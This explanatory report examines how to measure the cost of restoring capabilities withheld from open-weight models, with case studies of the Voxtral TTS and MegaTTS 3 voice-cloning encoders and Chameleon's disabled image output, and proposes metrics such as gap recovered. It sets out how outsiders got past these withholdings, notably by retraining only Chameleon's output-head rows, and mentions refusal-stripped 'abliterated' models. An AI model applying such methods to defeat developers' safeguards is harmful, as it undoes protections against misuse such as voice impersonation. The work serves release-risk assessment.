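# Measuring what it costs to restore a capability withheld from an open-weight AI model

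## What is a withheld capability, and what goes into restoring it?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. People who download the weights can alter the model and run it on their own machines. Users of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude cannot do either, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

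In a partial release, a developer publishes a model's weights but leaves out a component, an output type, a variant of the model or a body of training data. The withheld capability is whatever the full model does, or would have learned to do, that the published model does not. Restoring the capability means getting the published model to do the same, to a stated level of performance.

Outsiders sometimes restore a withheld capability, and when they report what it took, they usually do so in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). GPU-hours are easy to count, but a small number of them is a poor measure of how hard the job was if processors are cheap to rent and the restorer mainly lacks suitable data or practical skill.

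### The parts of a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to shift its weights towards a new behaviour. An encoder turns an input, such as a recording, into numbers that the rest of the model can use. A decoder builds an output from such numbers. The output head is a small final layer that converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible output. Many models use tokens, which are units from a fixed list that can represent a piece of a word, a patch of a picture or a slice of sound.

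Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model from the French company Mistral, has all of these parts. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model turns text into speech. An encoder turns a voice sample of 3 to 30 seconds into audio tokens. The main network takes those tokens and the text as input, and at each step an output head scores 8,192 possible sound tokens. A smaller network fills in the acoustic detail, and a decoder turns the result into a waveform. The sample's tokens affect every later step, so the speech comes out in the sample's voice, which is called voice cloning.

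### Four ways to withhold

Mistral released the Voxtral TTS weights on 26 March 2026 under a licence that forbids commercial use, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026), but it left the audio encoder out of the published files. Anyone who supplies their own recording gets an error message, according to vLLM's *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a guide from the makers of a program for running models. The model can still speak in 20 preset voices, and Mistral's model card, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, directs users to the company's own platform for other voices. The encoder and its matching decoder together have only about 300 million of the system's roughly 4 billion parameters, but a small part can still need a great deal of data and skill to replace.

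Mistral's documentation page, *Voxtral TTS*, marks the model as deprecated since 31 October 2026 and directs new users to Voxtral Mini TTS 3. Mistral announced in *Voxtral 3* that customers can use the newer model through its service or run it themselves. Deprecation only withdraws the developer's recommendation. Copies already downloaded keep working, and the model card at one point showed 86,736 downloads in a month.

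Meta disabled image output in the versions of its Chameleon model that it released. Chameleon processes images and text as tokens in a single network. To make an image, the full version generates 1,024 image tokens, which a separate part converts into an image file (*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, 2024). In June 2024, Meta released what it called key components of Chameleon under a research-only licence (*Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, 2024). The two published sizes accepted images and text but returned only text, and Meta stated that it was not releasing the image generation model. Outsiders later restored the image output.

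A model that produces nothing useful may still be easy to repair. An experiment in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a reason to think so. The experimenters froze a small open language model, Pythia-160m, and trained a head on top of it to sort news stories into four topics. In the head, the output of a matrix B passes through a second matrix A and then to a classifier. For the "release", they set A to zero, so every story received the same scores and the output carried no information about the topic. They also multiplied B by a scale s, making fourteen versions with s ranging from 1 down to 0. At release, all fourteen versions gave bit-for-bit identical outputs.

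The attempt at restoration then trained only A, for 500 steps at one fixed learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Because the gradients for A pass through B, this training proceeds at a speed proportional to s². With s = 0.01 it runs ten thousand times more slowly than with s = 1, and with s = 0 it never starts. Versions that nobody could tell apart by their outputs therefore differ greatly in the amount of training this method needs. But a restorer could cancel the slowdown at s = 0.01 by multiplying the learning rate by ten thousand, and the experimenters claim no resistance, even at s = 0, against someone free to change the other weights. The number of training steps needed to restore a capability can therefore be interpreted only together with the method used.

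A developer can also withhold a capability by omitting training data. Suppose that Mistral had removed every Hindi recording before training its speech model. The withheld capability would be what the model would have learned from those recordings. Mistral would have no complete model, and so no missing part to put back. Restoring the capability would require finding Hindi recordings and training the model on them. The restorer would also have to estimate the target performance, because there would be no full model to compare the result with.

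The last way is to publish one variant of a model and keep another. Often the unpublished one is the base model, which is the model after its main training but before the tuning that shapes its behaviour. Voxtral TTS is a mild example. Liu and colleagues compare the model before and after a round of tuning on preferred and rejected samples, using the word error rate, the share of words in the generated speech that a transcription program gets wrong. Tuning cut the rate from 4.08% to 0.83% in German but raised it from 3.39% to 4.99% in Hindi (though an automatic rating of naturalness rose slightly in Hindi too). Mistral published one set of weights, evidently the tuned one, since the paper's main results match it. Nothing suggests that the company kept the earlier variant back as a precaution, but a user who wants the lower Hindi error rate cannot download that variant and would have to train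 the published model to reach it.

### Compute, data and expertise

Restoration takes compute, data and expertise, and each needs a unit of its own.

Compute is easy to report in GPU-hours, with the type of processor named. Data is counted in examples or hours of recording, but the count is of little use unless the report also states where the material came from and whether the restorer had permission to use it. Restoration is usually short of paired data, meaning examples that join an input to its desired output, such as a caption and its image. Liu and colleagues trained on recordings paired with transcripts, which another Mistral model wrote. Anybody with a good transcription model can easily produce transcripts, but they still need the recordings, and the quantities can be very large. Willison's *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced* quotes a passage in which the developers of Qwen3-TTS,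 an open speech model, report more than 5 million hours of speech.

Expertise is harder to count. The obvious unit is the person-hour, with some description of the person, because an hour from someone who has trained speech models before is not equivalent to an hour from a newcomer. Much of what the experienced person brings is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and do not fully write down. Some of it is published. Liu and colleagues mention that one common way of adjusting for the length of a sample made their tuning unstable, and that longer training on synthetic data made the speech more robotic. Each remark takes only a line or so, but the finding behind it presumably took failed runs and people to listen to the results. A team with the same processors and recordings, but without those remarks, might well have to repeat that work. The paper gives neither the GPU-hours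 nor the hours of audio used to make the model, so a would-be restorer can learn a good deal about the method from it but almost nothing about how much compute and data the work would take.

A single total in dollars is not enough to describe the inputs, partly because they cannot replace one another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that when a group needs several inputs in parallel before starting, it must wait for the slowest one. Suppose a group can rent processors in a day and hire an engineer in a month, but needs half a year to collect the paired data. It cannot start for half a year, and halving the price of processors would save some money without bringing that date forward. The data is the bottleneck input, the one whose shortage limits the result while more of the others brings little. A dollar total would not show which input that is.

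### First-time, repeat and download cost

The cost also depends on whether a group is the first to restore the capability. The first-time cost is what the first group spends, including failed attempts and the small pilot runs it used to choose its settings. The repeat cost is what a later group spends when it follows a published recipe. It should be lower, perhaps much lower, because the later group does not have to search for a recipe that works.

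Downloading a model that someone else has already restored costs almost nothing. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search word "abliterated", a label for models altered so that they stop refusing requests. Removing refusals is a different job from restoring a missing encoder, but in both cases, once one person has done the work and shared the result, anyone with an internet connection and enough disk space can download it.

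The first-time cost deserves more attention than it gets, because an omission works only until one group restores the capability and shares it. After that, the repeat cost matters only to people who cannot get the shared copy or do not trust it. For everyone else, the omission has more or less stopped working.

Withholding a capability may never have worked if a substitute was available. Qwen3-TTS, which Willison noted in January 2026, was released openly with voice cloning from three seconds of audio, two months before Mistral published Voxtral TTS without its encoder. Mistral also sells speech through its service, at $0.016 per 1,000 characters according to Slator, or $16 per million. Someone who only wanted a cloned voice in the spring of 2026 had little reason to restore Voxtral's encoder.

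### Why a developer needs the number beforehand

A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. The provider of a hosted model can monitor how people use it and withdraw it if problems appear, but a developer that publishes weights with a capability withheld must judge in advance how long that capability will stay missing. A measured restoration cost is evidence for that judgement.

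Commey offers a way to think about the delay. For each kind of actor there is a waiting time until that actor can use an adequate substitute for the capability. Substitutes arrive by several routes, among them theft, independent development and a competitor's release, and the actor takes whichever comes first. If route j has a constant rate λ_j per year and the routes are independent, the rates add up and the expected wait is

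1 / (λ_1 + λ_2 + …).

Commey's baseline uses a total rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries (an expected wait of about 1.05 years) and 0.70 a year for ordinary defenders (about 1.43 years). These figures are model inputs that nobody has measured.

Commey writes about withholding whole models, but restoring an omitted part can be added as one more route. If the rate for the other routes stays at 0.95 and restoration would take ten years on average, a rate of 0.1, the expected wait falls only from 1.05 years to 0.95. If restoration takes three months on average, a rate of 4, the wait falls to between ten and eleven weeks. Quick restoration therefore limits how much delay an omission can cause, but slow restoration does not guarantee a long delay, because the other routes remain open. Assuming that the routes are independent may also make the developer's forecast of the delay too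 long, since one published recipe could speed up several routes at once.

### MegaTTS 3: a restored capability with no price attached

Evidence of this kind is often missing even where somebody has clearly done the work. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a speech model called MegaTTS 3 in March 2025. ByteDance wrote on the model's page that it had not uploaded the encoder's parameters "for security issues". Users could work only with voice files that the company had already converted. They could submit clips of up to 24 seconds, and ByteDance would publish the converted files after checking the voices for safety problems.

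In *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3*, the user twpc objected that outsiders could find and fix vulnerabilities if they had the encoder, and that withholding it kept them from studying the system properly. The point about study is fair. The argument about vulnerabilities applies better to software bugs than to voice cloning, where the likely harm is that somebody impersonates a real person, which code review can't fix.

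*MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a public demonstration page, credits an unofficial encoder to a user called ACoderPassBy and reports that cloning now works "pretty well for some specific use-cases". By about July 2025 another user, drbaph, had uploaded the whole system, including the encoder, in *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE*. From then on, anyone could get the whole system by downloading a 4.39 GB package.

It is less clear what the first restoration required. Neither the demonstration page nor the description that comes with *MegaTTS3-WaveVAE* gives GPU-hours, the quantity of data or hours of work, though ACoderPassBy may have published such figures elsewhere. "Pretty well" doesn't specify a level of performance either, so it is hard to say how much of ByteDance's own cloning ability was restored. The dates give a rough upper limit on calendar time, about four months from the official release to the complete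 package. ACoderPassBy may have needed all of that time or a single weekend, and others may have tried earlier and given up without telling anyone.

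## What did restoring Chameleon's image generation cost?

Chameleon's restoration is far better documented than that of MegaTTS 3. In July 2024, a month after Meta published the model without image output, a Chinese research group released a version that could make images again and reported that restoring the ability took about half an hour on eight processors. The group later described many of its other experiments, including several that failed, so readers can compare that figure with a fuller account of the work.

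### How Chameleon makes an image

Chameleon produces images the way it produces sentences, one token at a time. A separate network, the image tokenizer, translates between pictures and tokens. *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of tokenizer. An encoder summarises each patch of the picture as a list of numbers, finds the closest entry in a fixed table (the codebook) and keeps only that entry's ID. A decoder turns the IDs back into a picture. Chameleon's codebook has 8,192 entries. Each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a grid of 32 by 32 patches, or 1,024 tokens.

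At each step the layers of the main network compute an internal state, a vector h, from all the tokens so far. The output head has a row of weights w_k for each token k in the model's vocabulary, and it scores that token by multiplying the row with the state. The probability of token k is

p_k = exp(w_k · h) / Z, where Z = Σ_j exp(w_j · h).

The layers below the head therefore do nearly all the work of predicting what comes next.

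The published Chameleon still had almost all of this, including the decoder that the restored model uses to generate images. Meta wrote that it had safety-tuned the released models and that risks remained, but did not explain in its announcement how it had switched off image output.

### Four GPU-hours

The restored model is Anole, from the Generative AI Research Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Chern and colleagues froze most of the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon and trained only the rows of the output head that belong to image tokens, which hold fewer than 40 million parameters, or less than 0.6% of the model. They used 5,859 images from the art portion of LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned images. At 1,024 tokens each, the images make about 6 million image tokens. Training took around 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs, or 4 GPU-hours, which a student could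 afford.

It is less clear how well the 4 GPU-hours restored image generation. The paper shows and praises a selection of Anole's pictures, including a croissant in a café and dinosaurs in Times Square, but gives no benchmark score or ratings by outside judges. It also does not report how many images the team generated for each one it printed. *Anole*, the project page by Chern, Su and colleagues, says the model has an "exceptional ability to follow nuanced instructions", although the paper lists more precise instruction following as future work.

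The figure also leaves out other people's labour. Most of Anole's code for running the model came from Meta. Chern and colleagues also thank the contributors to a proposed addition to Transformers, a widely used open-source library for running and training models. They call the addition crucial to their training code, and without it they would presumably have had to write more themselves.

### What else the team tried

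*Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, an article in the 2025 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives a fuller account of how the team found the fault. The published Chameleon could describe a picture correctly, so the encoder and the main layers seemed to be working, and the team suspected the output head. They plotted its weights and saw that the rows for image tokens had abnormal values, as if someone had added noise to them. Any claim that Meta did so on purpose is a guess. After fine-tuning with three passes over about 6,000 images, the abnormal values were gone and the model could generate images.

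The team also trained all of Chameleon's parameters on the same images with the same settings, and that model produced only striped images. This is the most useful comparison in the record because only the choice of what to train differed. Full training gave the worse result even though updating the whole network takes more computing per step than updating one part of its head. This doesn't prove that full training can't work, because settings that suit 40 million parameters may be quite wrong for 7 billion. The team later got better results from full training.

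The team next tried to improve the pictures by training the head on more data, but moving to 30,000 high-quality images brought no noticeable gain. A prompt for a city at night with pedestrians produced an attractive city with no people. The team then added 100,000 images from JourneyDB, a collection of pictures made with the commercial image generator Midjourney. Faces and waterfalls improved somewhat, but the model still left out a guitar the prompt had asked for, and it did no better even on prompts from its own training set. Using the larger of Meta's two Chameleon models helped more. With the same method, the larger model scored roughly 10% higher on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt.

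In one experiment, the team trained the head on only four pictures of human faces. The resulting model could generate pictures of camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys.

### Where the ability was

A model cannot learn what a camel looks like from four portraits. They contain 4,096 image tokens in total, so at least half of the codebook's 8,192 entries never appeared as a correct answer during training. The camel must have come from the layers the team had frozen, which Meta had trained on pictures and text together. Those layers evidently still computed what the next patch of a camel should be, but they lacked a usable set of rows to turn that result into token IDs. A few thousand examples were enough to supply one. The Pythia experiment with the zeroed matrix reproduces this situation on a small scale.

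The article's evidence for the four-face result is sample pictures, without a score, so the quality of the camels is uncertain. But the fact that the model produced camels at all fits the explanation that training the head only gives access to what the frozen layers already hold. That would also explain why another 100,000 images added little.

Restoring Chameleon's image generation depended most on knowing which part to train. Getting recognisable pictures back took little compute or data. Someone who understands how such a model fits together could have tested its captions and plotted the weights in an afternoon. But a person without that understanding might well have trained the whole network, got striped images and concluded that Meta had removed the ability altogether.

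### Beyond the output head

Training the head alone could not improve the pictures much further, so the ICLR Blogposts team went back to training all the parameters, this time starting from Anole. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of the training images, fell to about 0.005, compared with about 5 when the team trained only the head. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 99.5% and 0.7% for the correct token. But the pictures were chaotic. A model that predicts its training images this confidently has most likely memorised them. The team itself attributes the chaotic pictures to the usual loss, which is calculated one token at a time and does not measure the picture as a whole.

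The team therefore added a second term to the loss, which compares the codebook features of the whole generated image with those of the original. In trials on 2,000 images, giving this term a weight of 0.5 prevented the collapse, while much higher weights made the pictures too smooth. Full training brought the 7-billion-parameter model to a GenEval score of over 0.39 (the maximum is 1), which the team considers comparable to that of the Chameleon version Meta withheld. A match on one benchmark may not amount to restoration. The article gives neither the GPU-hours nor the number of images for the full training run.

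Further training could also undo what the team had restored. When the team tuned Anole on text alone, the model lost its other abilities, including image generation. Tuning it on a mix of text and text-to-image examples preserved image generation, but the model could no longer alternate text and images in one answer, which had been Anole's main selling point.

### What is missing from the record

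Neither the paper nor the blog article gives the number of hours anyone worked. Meta published the weights on 18 June 2024 and the Anole paper dates from July, so its four authors had the weights for at most six weeks, which would be 24 person-weeks if they did nothing else. They may have begun preparing earlier, since Meta's own paper on Chameleon appeared in May. The true figure is probably much lower than 24 person-weeks, but even one person-week would cost far more than 4 GPU-hours.

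The discarded runs are only partly documented. If the training time for the head grew in proportion to the number of images, with the same number of passes, the run on 30,000 images would have taken about 20 GPU-hours and a run on 100,000 about 68, together some 22 times the published figure. Most of that doesn't belong in the first-time cost of Anole, because the team was trying to improve a model that already worked. Whatever the team tried before it examined the output head does belong there, but the team doesn't report it, or whether the striped images came before or after its success.

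The team writes that it "meticulously selected" the images, but it also leaves out its criteria, the number of images it looked through and the time this took. The four faces suggest that careful selection was hardly necessary to restore image output, though it may have made the pictures nicer.

### A better result from the same weights

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Lumina-mGPT*, started from the same Chameleon weights and trained on 10 million image-text pairs. Training their 7-billion-parameter model took seven days on 32 A100s, or 5,376 GPU-hours, which is 1,344 times Anole's figure. They trained in three stages, with pictures of about 512, 768 and then 1,024 pixels on a side. They also added tokens that give a picture's height and width and mark the end of each row, because a plain list of tokens doesn't distinguish a square picture from a wide one of the same area.

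Lumina-mGPT scored 0.56 on GenEval, against 0.39 for the full Chameleon. The 5,376 GPU-hours therefore produced a stronger capability than the one Meta withheld, and matching Chameleon should have taken fewer. Lumina-mGPT still sometimes drew people with impossible limbs, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues also admit that it followed prompts less well than leading models, which had trained on more than a billion pairs. The 10 million pairs used for Lumina-mGPT had apparently been collected for earlier work, since a previous model, Lumina-Next, had trained on the same text-to-image dataset. The GPU figure excludes the work of gathering and filtering them.

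Both groups tried z-loss, which adds a small penalty, 10⁻⁵ × (log Z)², to the training loss to discourage the scores in the output head from growing too large. Liu, Zhao and colleagues underestimated it at first because papers on this kind of model seldom mention it. Without it, the scores surged and training diverged, and they came to regard it as pivotal. The Anole team used a penalty of the same size on 10,000 mixed examples and saw no clear benefit. The team suggested that poor settings, too little data or the wrong kind of data might be the reason. Since both groups started from the same model and used the same formula, the difference in results probably came from tacit knowledge.

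Later in 2024, a third group changed the design. In *Orthus*, Kou, Jin and colleagues (2024) replaced the choice of a single codebook entry with a weighted blend of entries, and added a head that makes image patches by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They tuned 300 million parameters on 10,000 images, which took nine hours on eight A100s, or 72 GPU-hours. That produced only a base model. After further training on a larger mixture of data, Orthus scored 0.58 on GenEval. A Chameleon model that they tuned on the same mixture scored 0.43, so the better design accounted for the 0.15 difference.

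| Model | Training images reported | A100 GPU-hours reported | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Chameleon 7B, withheld by Meta | – | – | 0.39 |
| Anole, first release (Chern and colleagues) | 5,859 | 4 | no score published |
| Anole team, later full training (ICLR Blogposts) | not given | not given | over 0.39 |
| Lumina-mGPT 7B (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) | 10 million | 5,376 | 0.56 |
| Orthus (Kou and colleagues) | 10,000 for the base model | 72 for the base model | 0.58 after further training |

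A curve drawn through these figures would not reliably show the resources needed to reach a given level of quality. The rows differ in method as well as in resources used, and the table doesn't give the compute for two of the scores.

### What replaced them

Xin, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Lumina-mGPT's direct successor, *Lumina-mGPT 2.0*, from scratch, partly to escape Meta's licence and partly because starting from Chameleon had tied them to its image tokenizer. The tokenizer limits image quality because its decoder has to draw whatever the main network produces. When Xin and colleagues had several tokenizers rebuild ordinary photographs, Chameleon's scored 18.63 decibels for closeness to the original and the one they adopted scored 22.77 (higher is better). Better training of Chameleon's output head would not have closed that gap.

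Xin and colleagues report that training a new 7-billion-parameter model from scratch took 64 A100s four to five weeks, or roughly 43,000 to 54,000 GPU-hours. The first stage alone used 50 million images. The model scored 0.69 on GenEval, or 0.80 when GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, rewrote the prompts and an automatic judge picked the best of 16 pictures. Janus-Pro, another open model, had also reached 0.80. Even Lumina-mGPT used only 5,376 GPU-hours, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much training the later groups inherited from Meta.

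As with voice cloning, people who only wanted pictures already had an open substitute. SDXL, an image generator from 2023, scores 0.55 on GenEval, well above the Chameleon that Meta withheld. Anole's rarer ability was to mix text and pictures in one continuous answer. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) still used Anole as its base model, partly because it found that many open models could produce text or images but not both together. Newer models also handle text and images in a single system. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), which describes one of them, lists Anole among the earlier work.

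## When does a capability count as restored?

Anole used 4 GPU-hours and Lumina-mGPT used 5,376, but they reached different levels of performance. Because Anole's first release came without a score, we can't tell from these figures how much the extra computing improved performance. The compute used to restore a capability should be reported with a performance target, because almost any capability takes little compute to restore if the target is low enough. For example, a model that draws one recognisable camel in a hundred attempts can, in a sense, generate images again.

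Researchers who compare training methods ran into this problem earlier. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), some changes that speed up training also lower the model's final quality, and the drop may appear only after tens of passes through the data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), by Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, compares two training runs of the same image classifier, which finished with error rates of 24.0% and 24.4%. The lead changed several times during training, even counting only each run's best result so far, so which run was faster depended on the target error rate. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues propose fixing that target and timing how long each run takes to reach it.

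### Gap recovered

The natural target for a restoration is the full model, and the published model gives the starting point. Gap recovered is the share of the distance between them that the restorer has covered:

gap recovered = (restored score − published score) / (full score − published score)

A value of 0 means the restored model does no better than the published one, and 1 means it matches the full model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) originally defined the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to see how much of a strong model's ability emerges when a weaker model supplies its training labels.

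In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had filtered out 97% of the material on Rust, a programming language, and another on the unfiltered text. When the two models were equally good at predicting other text, the filtered one predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy and the unfiltered one with 76%. A restored model that reaches 64% has recovered (64 − 52) / (76 − 52), or half, of the gap, and one that reaches 70% has recovered three quarters. Dividing the restored model's score by the unfiltered model's would give 84% for the first of these, but it would also give 68% for the filtered model before any restoration.

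The measure becomes unreliable when the gap between the published and full models' scores is small. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), a weaker model scored 11.4% on 500 maths questions and a stronger one 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points. The ordinary margin of error for a score near 20% on 500 questions is about 3.5 points either way, which is over 40% of that gap. On a test of 5,000 questions, the gap between the same two models was 10.8 points. If the published model outscores the full one, the ratio has no meaning, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out for the original version of the measure. The restorer then needs a test that detects the withheld capability.

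### Correcting for guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. The usual correction subtracts the score that guessing would earn from both the model's score and the original's:

corrected retention = (score − chance) / (original score − chance)

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) found a case where this changes the conclusion completely. They studied pruning, which deletes whole layers from a model to make it smaller, and the short training runs that repair some of the damage. Pruning is only an analogy for withholding, because it damages many abilities at once, while a developer who withholds a capability tries to remove one and keep the rest. But in both cases, measuring the damage or the repair requires comparing the altered model with the original.

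They removed two of the sixteen layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and tested its general knowledge with 300 four-option questions. The original had scored 0.32, and the pruned model kept 0.76 of that score. After correction, the figure was −0.05. Both ratios fit 97 correct answers before pruning and 74 after it, and random guessing would give 75 on average:

74 / 97 = 0.76

(74 − 75) / (97 − 75) = −0.05

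The model did no better than guessing, although the raw figure makes it look as if it kept three quarters of its knowledge. The corrected figure is also fragile, as Dhoka and colleagues note, because the original model beat chance by only 22 answers, so each further correct answer would add nearly 0.05. For SmolLM2, another small model in the same experiment, the correction lowered the figure less, from 0.87 to 0.68.

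Chance can be higher than one divided by the number of options. If 60% of the correct answers on a yes-or-no test are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 0.6. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore sets chance at the score of the best constant answer. For tests that mix questions with different numbers of options, *MuseBench* (2026) corrects each question for guessing separately. A wrong answer to a four-option question then counts as −1/3 and a right one as 1, so a random guesser averages zero.

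Gap recovered usually needs no correction for chance, since subtracting the same chance score from all three terms leaves the ratio unchanged. The exception is a published model that cannot answer at all. Suppose it scores 0 on a four-option test and the full model scores 0.75. A restorer who trains the model to pick options at random raises its score to 0.25 and can claim to have recovered a third of the gap. Using 0.25 instead of 0 as the starting score removes that credit. The problem rarely arises when the model generates pictures or speech, because random output almost never passes for what was requested.

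### Scores above the original

The published Chameleon didn't generate images, so its GenEval score was effectively 0. The full version scored 0.39 and Lumina-mGPT scored 0.56, which gives a gap recovered of 1.44. The part above 1 shouldn't count as restoration, because a capability can't be more than fully restored.

A score above the original model's can hide losses in other abilities when the scores are averaged. After one of the repair runs on the pruned Llama, the model's ability to write structured data in a required format was 2.02 times the original's, because the training had taught it a format that the original handled poorly. Its mathematical ability was only 0.43 times the original's. The plain average over all six abilities that Dhoka and colleagues tracked was 1.015, which looks like a complete repair. They capped every ability at 1 before averaging and got 0.83.

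The same thing happened with programs that play Atari video games. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compared six programs, scoring each game on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. MuZero had the highest average, about 5,660%. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider but did about as well as random play on Venture. MuZero had the lowest average of the six when each game's score was capped at 100%.

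*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) argues against capping scores because a capped score cannot show how good a program is once it has passed the human level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, caps efficiency at 1.15 times the human baseline, which gives moderate credit for beating people. A restorer can avoid most of this trade-off by publishing each score uncapped, capping scores only to compute the average, and reporting the weakest ability alongside that average.

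### When the full model is out of reach

Marosi and Antal could test both models because they had trained both. An outsider usually has only the published model. Often the best substitute for testing the full model is the developer's own published score, which the Anole team used for Chameleon. The comparison is fair only if the restorer runs the test the same way the developer did. Dhoka and colleagues gave their models no worked examples in the prompt, and they note that this makes their scores lower than published scores obtained with examples. If a restorer tested that way but took the full model's score from a paper that used examples, the restoration would look worse than it was.

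Sometimes the developer sells access to the full model. Someone rebuilding Voxtral's encoder could have sent the same voice clips to Mistral's platform and compared the results, though a company can change the model behind a service without notice. If neither method is available, a range for the full model's score is better than a single guess. Suppose the published model scores 20, the restored one 60, and the full model probably between 70 and 90. The gap recovered is then between 57% and 80%.

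The full score may change even when both models are available. Marosi and Antal also asked their models to write Rust code and counted how often it compiled, meaning it passed the checks needed to turn source code into a working program. The filtered model's code compiled 18% of the time and the unfiltered model's 45%. After both models were trained further on unfiltered text, the rates were 37% and 41%. The filtered model had recovered 70% of the gap if the full score is taken as 45%, and 83% if it is taken as 41%. Either full score is defensible, but a report has to state which it uses.

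### What a high score can hide

The data used to restore a capability may resemble the test used to measure it. Dhoka and colleagues restored a model's mathematical ability with questions from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and measured the recovery on its test set. The two sets shared no questions but had the same style, and they warn that the recovery may look smaller on other mathematics. Anyone restoring a capability has an incentive to collect data that suits the chosen test, and may do so without noticing. A second test from an unrelated source is an easy way to guard against this.

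Restoration can also damage abilities the model still had. When Dhoka and colleagues lengthened the repair of SmolLM2 from 1 million training tokens to 4.48 million, its mathematics score rose from 0.15 of the original to 0.34, but its score for calling software tools correctly fell from 0.93 to 0.77. The Anole team's tuning on text alone did similar damage. If the developer withheld one capability from a generally useful model, a restored version that has lost half its other abilities isn't equivalent to the full model, although it may be enough for somebody with a single purpose. The restorer should run the same tests of other abilities before and after, and report any losses alongside the cost.

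Most restorations reach the public as demonstrations. A good sample proves that the model can produce such an output but gives almost no information on how often it does. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, someone who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one success (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). A reader who sees only that success can't distinguish this model from one that succeeds every time. Restorers can avoid this problem by choosing the prompts before looking at any output, reporting the share of successes over all of them, and counting every attempt if they pick the best of several. The number of prompts also matters. With 150 to 300 test items per ability, Dhoka and colleagues had margins of error of about 0.1 either way, too wide to separate a restoration of 80% from one of 90%.

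### A curve instead of a price

Further gains usually take more training as performance approaches the full model's level. The pruned Llama had kept 0.07 of its original score in mathematics. Training on 1 million tokens brought it to 0.38, and a separate run on 4.48 million brought it to 0.58. The first million tokens therefore added 0.31, while the extra 3.48 million added only 0.20. No single figure can describe this pattern, so a restorer who has results at several performance levels should publish them all.

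The table shows what such a curve might look like for a model whose developer has switched off its image output. All the numbers are invented. The restorer tries two methods, training only the output head and training the whole network.

| GPU-hours (invented) | Gap recovered, output head only (invented) | Gap recovered, whole network (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 60% | 40% |
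| 100 | 63% | 80% |
| 500 | 63% | 93% |

This project could accurately report that restoring the capability took 5 GPU-hours or 500, depending on how much of the gap must be recovered for it to count as restored. Training the head takes less compute to recover half the gap, but no amount of it recovers 80%. Someone who trained only the head might mistakenly conclude that the rest of the capability was gone.

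*COCO* (2016), a guide to comparing optimisation programs, describes two ways to read such results as cuts through a graph of quality against cost. A vertical cut fixes the budget and gives the quality reached, while a horizontal cut fixes the quality and gives the cost. The guide favours the horizontal cut because "half the cost" has a plain meaning, whereas "half the error" may be a trivial improvement on one problem and a very hard one on another. The horizontal cut suits a developer who wants to know how long an omission will last, and the vertical cut suits somebody with a budget of 20 GPU-hours.

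Each point on the curve should come from a run planned for that length. Many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, so a snapshot from the middle of a long run tends to score lower than a completed short run. Researchers also shouldn't extend the curve far beyond its last point. When Dhoka and colleagues fitted a curve to short pilot runs, it predicted that Llama's mathematical ability would recover fully at 4.48 million tokens, but the actual figure was 0.58 million.

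### Where to put the pass mark

People making decisions will still want one number, and a pass mark provides it. If two groups report the cost of recovering 90% of the gap on the same test, they have measured the same thing, even if their methods differ. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can ask whether that cost exceeds what a likely misuser could spend. Other fields also use pass marks. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, a benchmark for the speed of machines that run trained models, an image classifier must keep 99% of the reference model's 76.46% accuracy, so a machine that gains speed by dropping below about 75.7% fails. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* counts a task as solved at 90% after correcting for chance.

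The 90% mark is arbitrary. A model that has recovered 89% of the gap fails and one that has recovered 91% passes, though the two may be indistinguishable in use. A more serious problem is that the level that matters depends on the use. A cloned voice that has recovered only half the gap in a studio listening test might be good enough to deceive a relative over a bad telephone line, while an audiobook publisher might reject one that has recovered 95%. A developer worried about fraud who relied on the 90% mark would think the capability was safely out of reach long after a fraudster could use it. The mark should be based on the use that concerns the developer, and the curve should appear beside it for readers concerned about other uses.

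Dahl and colleagues concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary and see this as a reason to standardise it before the comparison starts. The same rule suits restoration, because a restorer who chooses the target after seeing the results can always set it just below what the last run achieved.

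## How is the compute counted?

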